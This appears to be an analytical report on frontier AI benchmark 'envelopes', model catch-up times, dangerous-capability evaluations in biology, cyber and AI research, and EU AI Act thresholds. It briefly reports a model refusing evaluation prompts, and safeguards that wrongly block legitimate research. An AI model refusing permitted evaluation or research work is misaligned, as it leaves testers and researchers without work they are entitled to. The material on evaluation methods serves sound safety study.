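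Changes in the tests add further uncertainty. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) points out that a forecast date means little unless its underlying scores are comparable, and that new benchmark versions and testing procedures often make them not comparable. The January 2026 comparison has this problem too, because its results come from different software and, for Cybench, from only some of the tasks.

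A forecaster can correct some of these errors soon after a model's release by judging its overall capability from its first published scores instead of its release date. A method like BenchPress can then estimate its other scores. For a model that seems well ahead of its predecessors, running even 50 questions from each important test would be safer than relying on those estimates.

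## How soon does one model reach an earlier envelope?

One AI model's average score on ten benchmarks passed that of the November 2025 envelope after about ten weeks. About four weeks later, another model beat the November 2025 record on all eight tests for which its developer published a score. Published scores don't show when a single model first beat all ten records.

### The test

The test compares the envelope on a chosen date, across a chosen set of benchmarks, with the scores of later models in order of release. It identifies the first model to match the envelope on average, the first to match at least 90% of the records, and the first to match them all.

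Tschalzev and colleagues argue that progress should also mean extending the best performance on individual datasets. However, they analyse a single snapshot of a leaderboard, so they don't measure how long one model takes to reach an earlier envelope.

Developers' own figures are enough for a small version of the test. It starts on 24 November 2025, when Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.5. On that date, Opus 4.5 held five of the ten records, according to Anthropic, and Gemini 3 Pro held the other five, according to Google DeepMind. The later scores come from the table Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6, from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) and from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*.

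| Test (%) | Record, November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (December) | Opus 4.6 (February) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (February) | GPT-5.4 (March) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 80.9 (Opus 4.5) | 80.0 | 80.8 | 80.6 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 59.3 (Opus 4.5) | 54.0 | 65.4 | 68.5 | 75.1 |
| MCP Atlas (work with several tools) | 62.3 (Opus 4.5) | 60.6 | 59.5 | 69.2 | 67.2 |
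| OSWorld (computer use) | 66.3 (Opus 4.5) | 47.3 | 72.7 | – | 75.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 37.6 (Opus 4.5) | 52.9 | 68.8 | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 91.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 92.4 | 91.3 | 94.3 | 92.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 34.5 | 40.0 | 44.4 | 39.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 45.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 45.5 | 53.1 | 51.4 | 52.1 |
| MMMU-Pro (text and images) | 81.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 79.5 | 73.9 | 80.5 | 81.2 |
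| MMMLU (exam in 14 languages) | 91.8 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 89.6 | 91.1 | 92.6 | – |
| Model's average | | 63.6 | 69.7 | 73.2 | 69.6 |
| Envelope's average on the same tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.4 | 65.3 | 60.2 |
| Records matched | | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 9 | 8 of 8 |

The ARC-AGI-2 record leaves out Deep Think, a slower mode of Gemini 3 that scored 45.1%. Every later model in the table also beat that score.

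At the start, Opus 4.5 was 2.0 points below the envelope over the eight tests other than the two versions of Humanity's Last Exam. Including those two would probably widen the gap, because Anthropic's models were then well behind on them. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 13.7% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 37.5%.

Opus 4.6 was the first model in the table to match the envelope on average. It was 4.2 points ahead but matched only half of the records. About three-quarters of its lead came from ARC-AGI-2, where it beat the record by 31 points. Without that test, its average lead would have been 1.2 points.

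GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March. To match 90% of the ten records, it also needed either 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified or 91.8% on MMMLU. The SWE-bench Verified score seems likely, since GPT-5.2 was within a point of it and GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on the harder SWE-bench Pro. The MMMLU score is more doubtful, since GPT-5.2 was 2.2 points short. A 90% match probably took at most about fourteen weeks, and the date of a complete match is unknown.

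On the eight tests where GPT-5.4 matched or beat the records, it scored an average of 9.3 points above the old envelope. The one-factor calculation predicted an overshoot like this. It also predicted that one model would take about two and a half times as long to match every record as to match their average, but the observed waits were fourteen weeks and ten weeks, a ratio of only 1.4. GPT-5.4 may have fallen short on one of the two tests where it has no score, in which case the wait for every record was longer than fourteen weeks. The ratio is also imprecise because it rests on only a handful of release dates.

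### Weaknesses of the comparison

Small changes in test conditions would alter several of these results. Opus 4.6 missed the SWE-bench Verified record by 0.1 points, but it scored 81.4% with a prompt that told it to use tools heavily and write its own tests first. On MCP Atlas it scored 59.5% at its highest effort setting and 62.7% at a lower one. Anthropic reported the 59.5% in its table to avoid cherry-picking. With the higher score on each test, Opus 4.6 would have matched seven records instead of five.

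OpenAI first reported 64.7% on OSWorld for GPT-5.3-Codex, its coding model, and then 74.0% with a new option that keeps screenshots at full resolution. If GPT-5.4 gained as much from that option, it would have scored 65.7% without it, just under the old record. Scores on Terminal-Bench also depend on the software around the model. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% in OpenAI's own software but 64.7% in Terminus-2, the program Anthropic used for the record. The same drop would take GPT-5.4 from 75.1% to 62.5%, which would still match the record.

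According to *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, a model's score can change by 1 to 3 points between runs of the same test, and by more than 5 points with different software. Whether a model matches every record will therefore often depend on noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of two records, by 0.3 and 0.5 points. If we count any score within one point of the record as a match, it matched at least nine of the ten records in February, regardless of what it would have scored on OSWorld.

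The choice of tests may matter even more. In November, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.4% on CharXiv Reasoning, which tests reading scientific charts, and 72.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding items on a computer screen. Opus 4.6 scored 61.5% and 57.7% without tools, according to the online summary *Claude Opus 4.6*. Adding these two tests would cut its lead over the old envelope from 4.2 points to 0.6. With tools, it scored 78.9% and 83.1%, so the result again depends on the settings.

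The ten scores also come from tests that developers were still reporting in early 2026. Developers tend to drop a test once most models have nearly solved it, which makes catch-up look slower than it was. They may also leave out tests on which a new model does badly, which would make catch-up look faster. The overall bias could be in either direction.

Later models are harder to add to the table. Google DeepMind compares Gemini 4 with its rivals on newer tests such as RiemannBench, and on a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam. Independent testers can't always fill the gaps. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or routed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

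### Bringing the strengths together

The most direct way to combine strengths in one model is to train it on more kinds of task. For reinforcement learning, a developer builds environments, such as simulated offices or software projects, where the model attempts a task and a program checks the result. Training then makes the actions that led to success more likely. If a model is weak at spreadsheets, its developer can add spreadsheet environments. Epoch AI notes that developers are investing heavily in such environments for particular industries.

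Distillation is a way to copy the skills of several specialist models into one. The developer trains a separate specialist for each field, collects its answers to questions in that field, and trains a single student model to imitate them. In one common version, the student learns to give each answer the same probability as the specialist does, by minimising

$$-\sum_k\sum_{x\in D_k}\sum_y p_k(y\mid x)\,\log q(y\mid x).$$

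Here $D_k$ is the set of questions in field $k$, $p_k(y\mid x)$ is the specialist's probability of giving answer $y$ to question $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ is the student's probability. Imitating a specialist usually takes less compute than learning the same skill by trial and error. But the student has to fit all the fields into one set of parameters, so it may not match every specialist.

Model merging avoids most of the extra training. If two specialists started as copies of one model with parameters $\theta_0$, and their training changed those parameters by $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, a developer can build a merged model with parameters

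$$\theta=\theta_0+\alpha(\Delta_1+\Delta_2).$$

With $\alpha=\tfrac12$, this is the plain average of the two specialists. Suppose, for simplicity, that the two skills depend on different directions in parameter space, and that the excess error on each skill grows with the square of the distance from its specialist. The average goes halfway to each specialist, which leaves a quarter of the excess error, so each skill keeps three-quarters of its gain. With $\alpha=1$, each skill keeps its full gain. If the skills instead require opposite changes to the same parameters, the changes cancel and both gains disappear.

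Merging in this way requires models with the same structure, and it works best when they were trained from the same starting model. A developer can therefore combine its own specialized models, but it can't merge in a rival's record-setting model if the rival keeps the parameters secret.

GPT-5.4 is a documented case of consolidation. OpenAI describes it as its first mainline reasoning model to include the coding capabilities of GPT-5.3-Codex.

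| Test (%) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 62.2 | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 55.6 | 56.8 | 57.7 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 47.3 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 65.8 | 77.3 | 82.7 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 70.9 | 70.9 | 83.0 |
| FinanceAgent (financial analysis) | 59.5 | 54.0 | 56.0 |

OpenAI gives scores for all three models on ten tests, including these six. GPT-5.4 beat both earlier models on eight of the ten and averaged 2.8 points above their joint envelope. It fell below the envelope on FinanceAgent and Terminal-Bench. The 2.2-point gap on Terminal-Bench may be noise, since Opus 4.5's score on that test had a standard error of 1.3 points even with 1,335 attempts.

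This consolidation may have been unusually easy. GPT-5.3-Codex had already caught up with GPT-5.2 on nine of the ten tests, and its average was only about half a point below the envelope of the two. The announcement also doesn't state whether OpenAI used distillation, merging or new training, so we can't tell from this case which method works best.

### What keeps strengths apart

Suppose two developers have equal computing power for training. One uses all of it on a single skill, and the other divides it evenly among ten skills, including that one. If a score rises by 3 points each time the computing power behind that skill doubles, the second developer is $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ doublings behind on the shared skill, or about 10 points. If its computing power doubles every six months, it will reach the first developer's original score after about 20 months. This assumes that training on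 one skill doesn't help the other nine. If it does help, the wait is shorter.

Training on one skill can also damage another, because both depend on the same parameters. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old tasks into the new training, but this uses part of the training budget. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Opus 4.7 improved on Opus 4.6 in software engineering and vision but got worse at retrieving several items from a long text. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 89.6% on MMMLU, down from 91.0% for GPT-5.1. Developers change many things between versions, so gains in other skills may not have caused either decline.

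Companies also have different commercial priorities. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 virtually tied in April, with overall scores of 57.3, 57.2 and 56.8. But Anthropic led on professional work, Google on five tests of knowledge, science and following instructions, and OpenAI on three others that included long coding tasks. By then at least one model had matched much of the November envelope, but no single model matched all of the new one.

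The differences could be large. On GDPval-AA, which rates models by blind comparisons of two models' work, Google's own table lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1,317 points and Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet 4.6 at 1,633. With that gap, Sonnet's work should win about 86% of direct comparisons, even though Gemini 3.1 Pro had just beaten most of the old records.

A developer may prefer a cheaper model to one that sets more records. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* emphasises that Opus 5 comes within 0.5% of Fable 5's best result on a coding test at half the cost per task.

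Companies sometimes hold a skill back deliberately. Anthropic reports in *Claude Opus 4.7* that it experimented during training with ways to reduce the model's cybersecurity abilities without reducing the others. It kept the stronger Claude Mythos Preview in limited release. Anyone forecasting that one model will match an envelope therefore has to specify whether they mean any existing model or one that the public can use.

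Narrow scientific systems are harder still to absorb. A weather model takes in grids of temperature, pressure and wind and produces the grids for a few hours later. Its parameters don't correspond to those of a language model, so a developer can't merge the two by adding up their parameter changes. Distillation would require the language model to read and write such grids accurately, which would cost more than most customers would pay. Letting the language model call the weather model as a tool is much easier. The combined system can then match the record, but it consists of two models.

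### A deep or a contingent world

These mechanisms matter most in the contingent world that Epoch AI describes, because in the deep world there is little to combine. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, is an example of the contingent world. Early large language models are an example of the deep world, because they learned to predict ordinary web text and overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

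In a deep world, a model that is strong enough should beat all the old records at about the same time, including those on obscure tests that no developer trained for. Catch-up time would depend on the pace of general progress and hardly at all on how many skills the envelope covers. In a contingent world, records should fall first where developers invest most, and adding more skills should lengthen the wait, as in the budget example. Epoch AI expects progress to remain broad in that case, but only while growth and investment let developers keep paying for it. A fall in investment would then lengthen catch-up times, particularly on tests of skills with few commercial uses.

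The small test above slightly favours the contingent view. In log-odds, which allow for the ceiling on each test, Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 by 1.30 on ARC-AGI-2, 0.30 on OSWorld and 0.04 on MMMLU, and got worse by 0.12 on MCP Atlas. A single ability could still produce such uneven gains if some tests are more sensitive to it than others. The ARC-AGI-2 result is especially hard to interpret because Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6 on public puzzles from the first version of the test, though not specifically for the second. The gain could come from general progress or from practice on similar puzzles.

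Epoch AI suggests creating a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions that can't have leaked into training, and checking whether its scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Tests on which leading models do badly also attract more attention, which could make specific weaknesses look more common than they are.

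Repeating the catch-up test with two sets of benchmarks would help with the first difficulty. One set would contain popular tests, and the other would contain private tests of work that developers have little reason to train for. Similar catch-up times would support the deep view, and much longer times on the private tests would support the contingent view. Developers could get stronger evidence by adding training for one skill at a time and measuring how much the others improve. Anthropic came close to this experiment when it tried to reduce cybersecurity abilities in Opus 4.7, but its announcement compares the result only with Mythos Preview, which was stronger overall.

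Opus 5's large lead on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles in July 2026 is better evidence that one skill can advance without the others, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) judged the model no more capable overall than Fable 5. Yet GPT-6 Astra had overtaken Opus 5 on the puzzles by September. Even if each skill needs separate work, another developer that can do that work can catch up quickly.

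## What can a dangerous-capability evaluation conclude from the envelope?

The envelope is better evidence that a danger is absent than that any one model poses it. If no AI model can do a step that a harmful project requires, nobody can complete that step by choosing a different model. But even if each step has a model that can do it, there may be no single model that can do them all.

### Ruling out and ruling in

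Dangerous-capability evaluations mostly cover biology, cyber operations and automated AI research. In biology, Anthropic looks for two levels of danger. At the lower level, a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. At the higher level, it can replace the few world-leading specialists a team would need to develop new ones. Some tests are automated, such as virology questions. Anthropic also runs red teaming, in which experts test what they could plan with the model's help, and uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves people's results.

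Cyber evaluations test whether a model can find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks. AI research evaluations use tasks such as speeding up the training of a language model, mainly to determine whether a model could replace a developer's research staff or greatly accelerate the staff's work.

An evaluation rules out a dangerous capability if the model fails at something the harmful project requires. Passing the same test doesn't show that the model has the capability, because the project usually requires other things too. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a virology test where experts average 0.22, yet Anthropic concluded that it couldn't replace leading specialists. Opus 5 also exceeded the top human thresholds on all but two of Anthropic's automated AI research tasks, so Anthropic no longer uses these tasks to rule out dangerous research abilities. It relies more on its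 own staff, who used Opus 5 daily and found it far from able to replace them. The independent evaluator METR (2026) judged it "unlikely" that the later Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but stressed that this judgment was uncertain.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes two direct ways to test for danger. A bottleneck assessment tests one ability that experts consider necessary for serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, so it is mainly useful for ruling out danger. A threat simulation has people or models attempt a large part of a realistic scenario, often with a control group that has no access to the model, and it comes closer to showing that a model is dangerous.

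A low envelope on a bottleneck test extends the first kind of result to every model in the set, but only if the testers got each model's best work. A model may score low because it refuses to answer or lacks a tool that a real user would have. Several models that check one another's work might also succeed at a task that each fails alone, and the envelope wouldn't show that.

### A three-step project

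A high envelope is harder to interpret, as a harmless example shows. Suppose a local historian wants to put an old weather diary online and must transcribe the handwriting, turn the readings into a clean table and build a searchable website. The project succeeds only if all three steps succeed, and success on one step doesn't affect the chance of success on another.

| | Transcribing | Cleaning | Building the site | Whole project |
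|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 60% | 60% | 32% |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | 60% | 32% |
| Model C | 60% | 60% | 90% | 32% |
| Best model for each step | 90% | 90% | 90% | 73% |

Any one model completes the project with probability $0.9\times0.6\times0.6=0.324$. A historian who uses the best model for each step succeeds with probability $0.9^3=0.729$. The envelope therefore overstates what one model can do but accurately describes what this historian can do.

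The relative difference is larger for longer projects. With ten steps and ten such specialists, the team would succeed 35% of the time and a single model less than 1% of the time. This effect is hard to see in average scores, because the envelope's average is 90% in both cases and a single model's falls only from 70% to 63%.

The historian can do this without oracle selection by knowing which model is best at each kind of step, and published benchmarks may well show that. Someone who picked a model at random for each step would succeed only 34% of the time, hardly more often than with one model.

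Passing work between models can also cause errors. The team has two handovers, but it still does better than a single model if at least two-thirds of handovers succeed.

Retries can matter as much as combining models. If the historian can recognise a failed step and retry it once, a single model completes the project 70% of the time, almost as often as the team does without retries. The team with retries succeeds 97% of the time. Failures are easy to recognise when an attack on software either works or doesn't, but harder in open-ended biological research, where a mistake may not show up until an expensive experiment fails.

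People can also supply a missing skill. If the historian can clean the table with 90% reliability, model A alone gives a 49% chance of success. In a defensive exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had teams of PhD-level biologists and experts on language models plan protection against an imaginary crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell their plans from the others, and one general team beat a specialist team on every measure. Five teams provide only weak evidence about the size of the remaining gap, but the results suggest that people using a model don't necessarily share its weaknesses.

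Evaluators can easily miss such combinations. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that bottleneck assessments usually test models one at a time, while an attacker could use one model for ideas and another for the details of carrying them out. A developer might correctly conclude that its own model fails at a necessary step without knowing that a competitor's model can do it.

### Do dangerous abilities follow general capability?

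If dangerous abilities closely follow general capability, specialists like models A, B and C should be rare. The envelope would then usually describe one strong model, and evaluators could judge much of a model's danger from its ordinary benchmark scores.

Early evidence for a close link came from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied whether developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety. They calculated a general score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of 12 benchmarks, which captured 71% of the variation. They then correlated that score with results on a range of safety tests.

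One of these was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge. More capable models answered more of the questions correctly. Ren and colleagues reversed the scores so that a higher number meant less hazardous knowledge, which made the correlations with general capability negative, at −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cybersecurity.

These correlations are about what an ordinary test would produce. The benchmarks in the study correlated with one another at 0.675 on average. A further test with the same correlations would correlate with the combined score of the twelve at about

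$$\frac{12\times0.675}{\sqrt{12+132\times0.675}}=0.81.$$

So in 2024, hazardous knowledge correlated with general capability at least as strongly as most other knowledge and reasoning did. But the sample ranged from a model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, one of the largest open models of the time, and that wide range probably raised the correlations. The questions also tested knowledge, which is only part of what a harmful project requires.

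Newer cyber tests come closer to measuring what a model does. ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs web programs in Chrome. It records how many of 16 stages the model reaches, from triggering a crash to taking full control of the program. Anthropic ran four of its models on each flaw five times, both with and without prompts to keep trying. The averages below cover only the runs with those prompts, and the complete attacks come from both kinds of run.

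| Model | Average stages reached, of 16 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |

Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skills to general progress, because it didn't deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks. If that is right, the jump from 2 complete attacks by Opus 4.8 to 99 by Opus 5 is strong evidence that general progress can produce a dangerous ability. Because an attack is a chain of stages, an increase in stages reached can also produce a much larger increase in complete attacks. Opus 5 reached less than twice as many stages as Opus 4.8 but completed about fifty times as many attacks.

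The link is looser between models of similar general capability. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on Anthropic's general index and Mythos 5 scored 161.3, yet Mythos 5 completed a third more attacks. General capability could still explain part of that difference, since the 95% range around each index score is eight or nine points wide. Anthropic also considered tests on simulated computer networks by the UK government's AI Security Institute, and placed Opus 5 above Opus 4.8 but below Mythos 5 in cyber ability. Two months later, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test it reported.

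Other cyber results are also mixed. The dominant component in the 23 cybersecurity tasks shows only that scores on cyber tests correlate with one another, not that they correlate with general capability. The failed Cybench forecasts suggest that any link with general capability can change quickly.

In biology, how well a model's position on the general index predicts its results depends on what the test measures. On the virology questions, Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5, as their positions on the index would suggest. Anthropic then had both models plan a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a very similar one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in the other, because it got stuck checking its own work. There were only three runs, and they used an early version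 of Opus 5, but they are a reason not to infer the result of a long project from scores on short tests.

Expert ratings don't always rise with general capability either. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as generally more capable than its earlier models. But the biology experts who had worked with both Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 rated the newer model's help as equal or worse. The panel was small, and a modest improvement may not show up in an expert's rating.

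There is less evidence on AI research. Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, from general capability, but they had results for only eight leading models. Opus 5 did better than Mythos 5 on three of six tasks in Anthropic's own suite and worse on the other three, although their general scores are similar. Both score far higher than earlier models on several of these tasks, but short tasks with automatic scoring reveal little about research judgement.

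The link is therefore strong for hazardous knowledge and for cyber progress across generations of models. It is weaker when comparing models of similar strength and for long biological projects. It is essentially untested for real attacks, because evaluators can't safely run them and successful ones are rare.

### Relative capability assessment

Relative capability assessment judges a new model by comparing it with models that evaluators have already tested. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to reach a favourable result: the new model scores consistently lower than a model that was safe to release without safeguards, or it scores about the same as a model that special safeguards made safe, and the developer will apply similar safeguards to the new one.

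The comparison uses both general and specialised scores. The Forum's examples are MMLU and GPQA for general knowledge, practical biology questions and the hazardous-knowledge test for biological risk, and SWE-bench for autonomous work. It recommends tests that correlate with broader capabilities and still distinguish between the best models. Testers should also use the same prompts for every model and check that low scores aren't due to refusals.

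According to the Forum, developers typically skip a full assessment when they expect a model to stay well below the frontier on broad measures such as GPQA. A relative assessment takes days, while a bottleneck assessment can take a couple of weeks. If a model improves on every earlier one, whether it needs further tests depends on how close it seems to a dangerous level, because a small gain matters more near that level.

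Whether a lower general score is reassuring depends on how much lower it is. Suppose general and dangerous scores are normally distributed across models, each with a standard deviation of 1, and correlate at $\rho$. If one model's general score is $\delta$ below another's, the chance that it nevertheless has the higher dangerous score is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\rho\,\delta}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho^2)}}\right).$$

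| General score lower by | Chance of a higher dangerous score, $\rho=0.875$ | Chance of a higher dangerous score, $\rho=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 0.5% | 21% |
| 1 standard deviation | 10% | 34% |
| 0.25 standard deviations | 37% | 46% |

Even with the high correlation that Ren and colleagues found for biology, a slightly lower general score is almost no evidence that a system lacks a dangerous capability, but a much lower score is good evidence unless there is a specific reason to expect the system to be unusually strong in that area.

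The Forum gives several such reasons. A model trained mainly on biological sequences could be dangerous despite poor general scores, so a low training budget shouldn't exempt it from testing. A model below the frontier could help with laboratory work if it gained the ability to interpret images. In these cases the general score is the wrong comparison, and experts have to consider how the model's unusual strength could remove an obstacle to harm.

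A relative assessment can also mislead if it compares a new model with the envelope. Suppose evaluators have judged models A, B and C in the diary example safe because each completes the project only 32% of the time. A new model, D, does every step with 85% reliability. It scores below the envelope on each step but completes the project 61% of the time, so it isn't as safe as the earlier models. Evaluators would have to compare D with a single model instead. If D were weaker than A on every step, it would also be less likely to complete the project.

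### General indices in system cards

Recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, often assess a model by comparing it with others. Anthropic concluded in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 didn't advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview, and that catastrophic risk therefore remained low with existing safeguards. A month later, it described Sonnet 5 as behind its Opus and Mythos models.

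Anthropic's general index is a modified version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index that includes internal benchmark results. Anthropic introduced it in April in the system card for Mythos Preview. To estimate the uncertainty of each score, Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic uses the index to place the model next to Mythos 5 and to show whether capability is rising faster than its past trend, which could be a sign that AI is accelerating AI research.

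Anthropic didn't rely on the index alone to judge whether Opus 5 was at the frontier. Opus 5 had the highest index score Anthropic had measured, though its lead was well within the uncertainty, and it matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on most automated biology tests. Anthropic still treated it as a model behind the frontier and ran only automated biology tests, without expert red teaming or uplift trials. Anthropic's main additional evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger was the protein-design experiment.

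That is weak evidence for omitting the tests that could have checked the conclusion. The decision also affected safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of biological safeguards as Opus 4.8, though it had restricted access to more kinds of biology research for Mythos 5. In September it applied the wider safeguards to Opus 5.5, although that model also fell short of the higher biological threshold.

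In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that risk evaluations of Opus take place in the "shadow" of Mythos. He considers it reasonable to apply the risk verdict on Mythos to a similar model, but only after confirming that the similar model's lower price and higher speed don't change the risk. This check is useful because a cheaper model with the same score per attempt could be more dangerous, since a user can afford more attempts. In the diary example, retries raised one model's success rate from 32% to 70%.

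### Early warnings and false alarms

The best argument for watching the envelope is that it can give warning before a danger spreads. On ExploitBench, complete attacks by Anthropic's Opus models rose from 2 to 99 between May and July 2026. Mythos 5 had already completed 132 in June, so the envelope showed several weeks in advance what a cheaper and more widely available model would be able to do.

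Using an envelope is also cautious when testers don't know which version of a model will be released. For each of Opus 5's biology tests, Anthropic reported the highest score that any training snapshot reached. A single snapshot may not have reached all these scores, but a later version might, and a user might find better prompts than the testers did. When a test is meant to rule out a dangerous ability, it makes sense to accept some overestimation to lower the risk of missing that ability.

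This caution leads to false alarms. Suppose ten equally able models have true scores 1.5 standard errors below a danger threshold. Each has about a 7% chance of crossing it by luck, so there is an even chance that at least one will. Retesting the record holder would expose many of these errors. It wouldn't remove the false alarm in the diary example, where the envelope's 90% success rate on every step is accurate but no single model completes the project even a third of the time.

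False alarms do harm because safeguards also block legitimate work. Anthropic let Opus 5 look for flaws in source code so that programmers could fix them, although earlier safeguards had blocked this. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic accepted more mistaken blocks to get a wider safety margin, and was working to reduce those blocks. If every high envelope led to the strictest safeguards, biologists and security researchers would lose help from models that couldn't carry out a dangerous project alone.

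Missed dangers are the more serious problem, because an envelope can record only abilities that some model has shown. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 at developing attacks but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview, so an envelope of Anthropic's models without the Mythos line would have shown almost no complete attacks in May. It could have described the models of that time accurately without showing what a larger jump in capability would bring. A trend in general capability might have given more warning, but only if someone already knew how general capability relates to the ability to complete attacks.

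New ways of using existing models can cause the same kind of surprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, doubts that current biology evaluations would detect when someone finds a way around the models' weaknesses. He also wants Anthropic to state which higher scores would have triggered its stricter biological threshold. In the exercise he quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought their task would have been impossible in the allotted 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, yet no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Scores on parts of a task can therefore improve while the whole task still fails, until someone supplies what is missing.

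Evaluators could test combinations more directly by adding a third group to a threat simulation that compares people working without AI to people using the best single model. The third group would get several models and a table of their strengths. If it did no better than the single-model group, the envelope would overstate the danger from users who combine models. If it did much better, testing one model at a time would miss a risk that already exists.

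## Should thresholds be tied to the most capable model?

Comparing a new model with the most capable existing one is a good way to decide how closely to test it, but a poor way to decide when it no longer needs safeguards. European Union law and some company policies use this comparison, while American state laws set thresholds at fixed amounts of computing power. The comparison is ambiguous when different models lead on different tasks, because it could mean comparing the new model with the best single model or with the envelope of best scores.

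### The European rule

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. A model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which Article 3(64) defines as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold without a new law.

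In *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects the level that counts as "most advanced" to rise as models improve. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass $10^{25}$ operations. The provider can then use actual or forecast benchmark scores to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but it has the burden of proof. Safeguards don't count as a reason for exemption.

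Forecast scores are weak evidence of whether a model near the threshold will cross it. They can be several points off even for an existing model with some known scores, and before training, the provider also has to guess the model's general capability.

A model trained with fewer than $10^{25}$ operations can match the most advanced models, in which case it meets the definition and the extra duties apply. But the duty to notify currently applies only when a model passes the compute threshold or when someone modifies a covered model with enough additional compute. The Commission might therefore learn about such a model only from its own monitoring or from an alert by its scientific panel.

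The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The law firm's summary of that summer's amendments to the Act lists no change to the compute threshold. France and Germany had wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their companies (Bertuzzi, 2025), and experts who had helped draft the EU's code of practice made a similar request (MLex, *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code*, 2025). In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, and tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

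### A benchmark test for "most advanced"

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggest replacing guesses from compute with a score from benchmarks. They wrote the proposal for the Commission's research service, but it isn't the Commission's position. They give each benchmark a weight from the first principal component of a matrix of more than 30 models. In their example,

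$$\text{score}=2.60\,m+3.27\,q+2.30\,h+1.98\,c-5.25,$$

where $m$, $q$, $h$ and $c$ are a model's results, between 0 and 1, on MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond, the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval. A model has high-impact capabilities if its score is at least that of a reference model, which the regulator would choose. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, with a score of 0.99.

A model with the same score on all four tests would reach this bar at 61.5%, since $(0.99+5.25)/10.15=0.615$. A higher score on one test can also make up for a lower score on another. For example, one extra point on GPQA Diamond offsets a loss of about 1.7 points on HumanEval.

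To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would first screen out weak models. A model that scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests, and the next step sets minimum scores of 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH. This screening can contradict the formula. A model with 64% on MMLU-Pro and 80% on the other three tests would score 2.45, far above the threshold, but would be screened out at the first step. Such a profile would be unusual because scores on these tests correlate strongly, and the percentages are only illustrative. Still, a regulator who wanted to catch specialist models would have to set the minimum scores very low.

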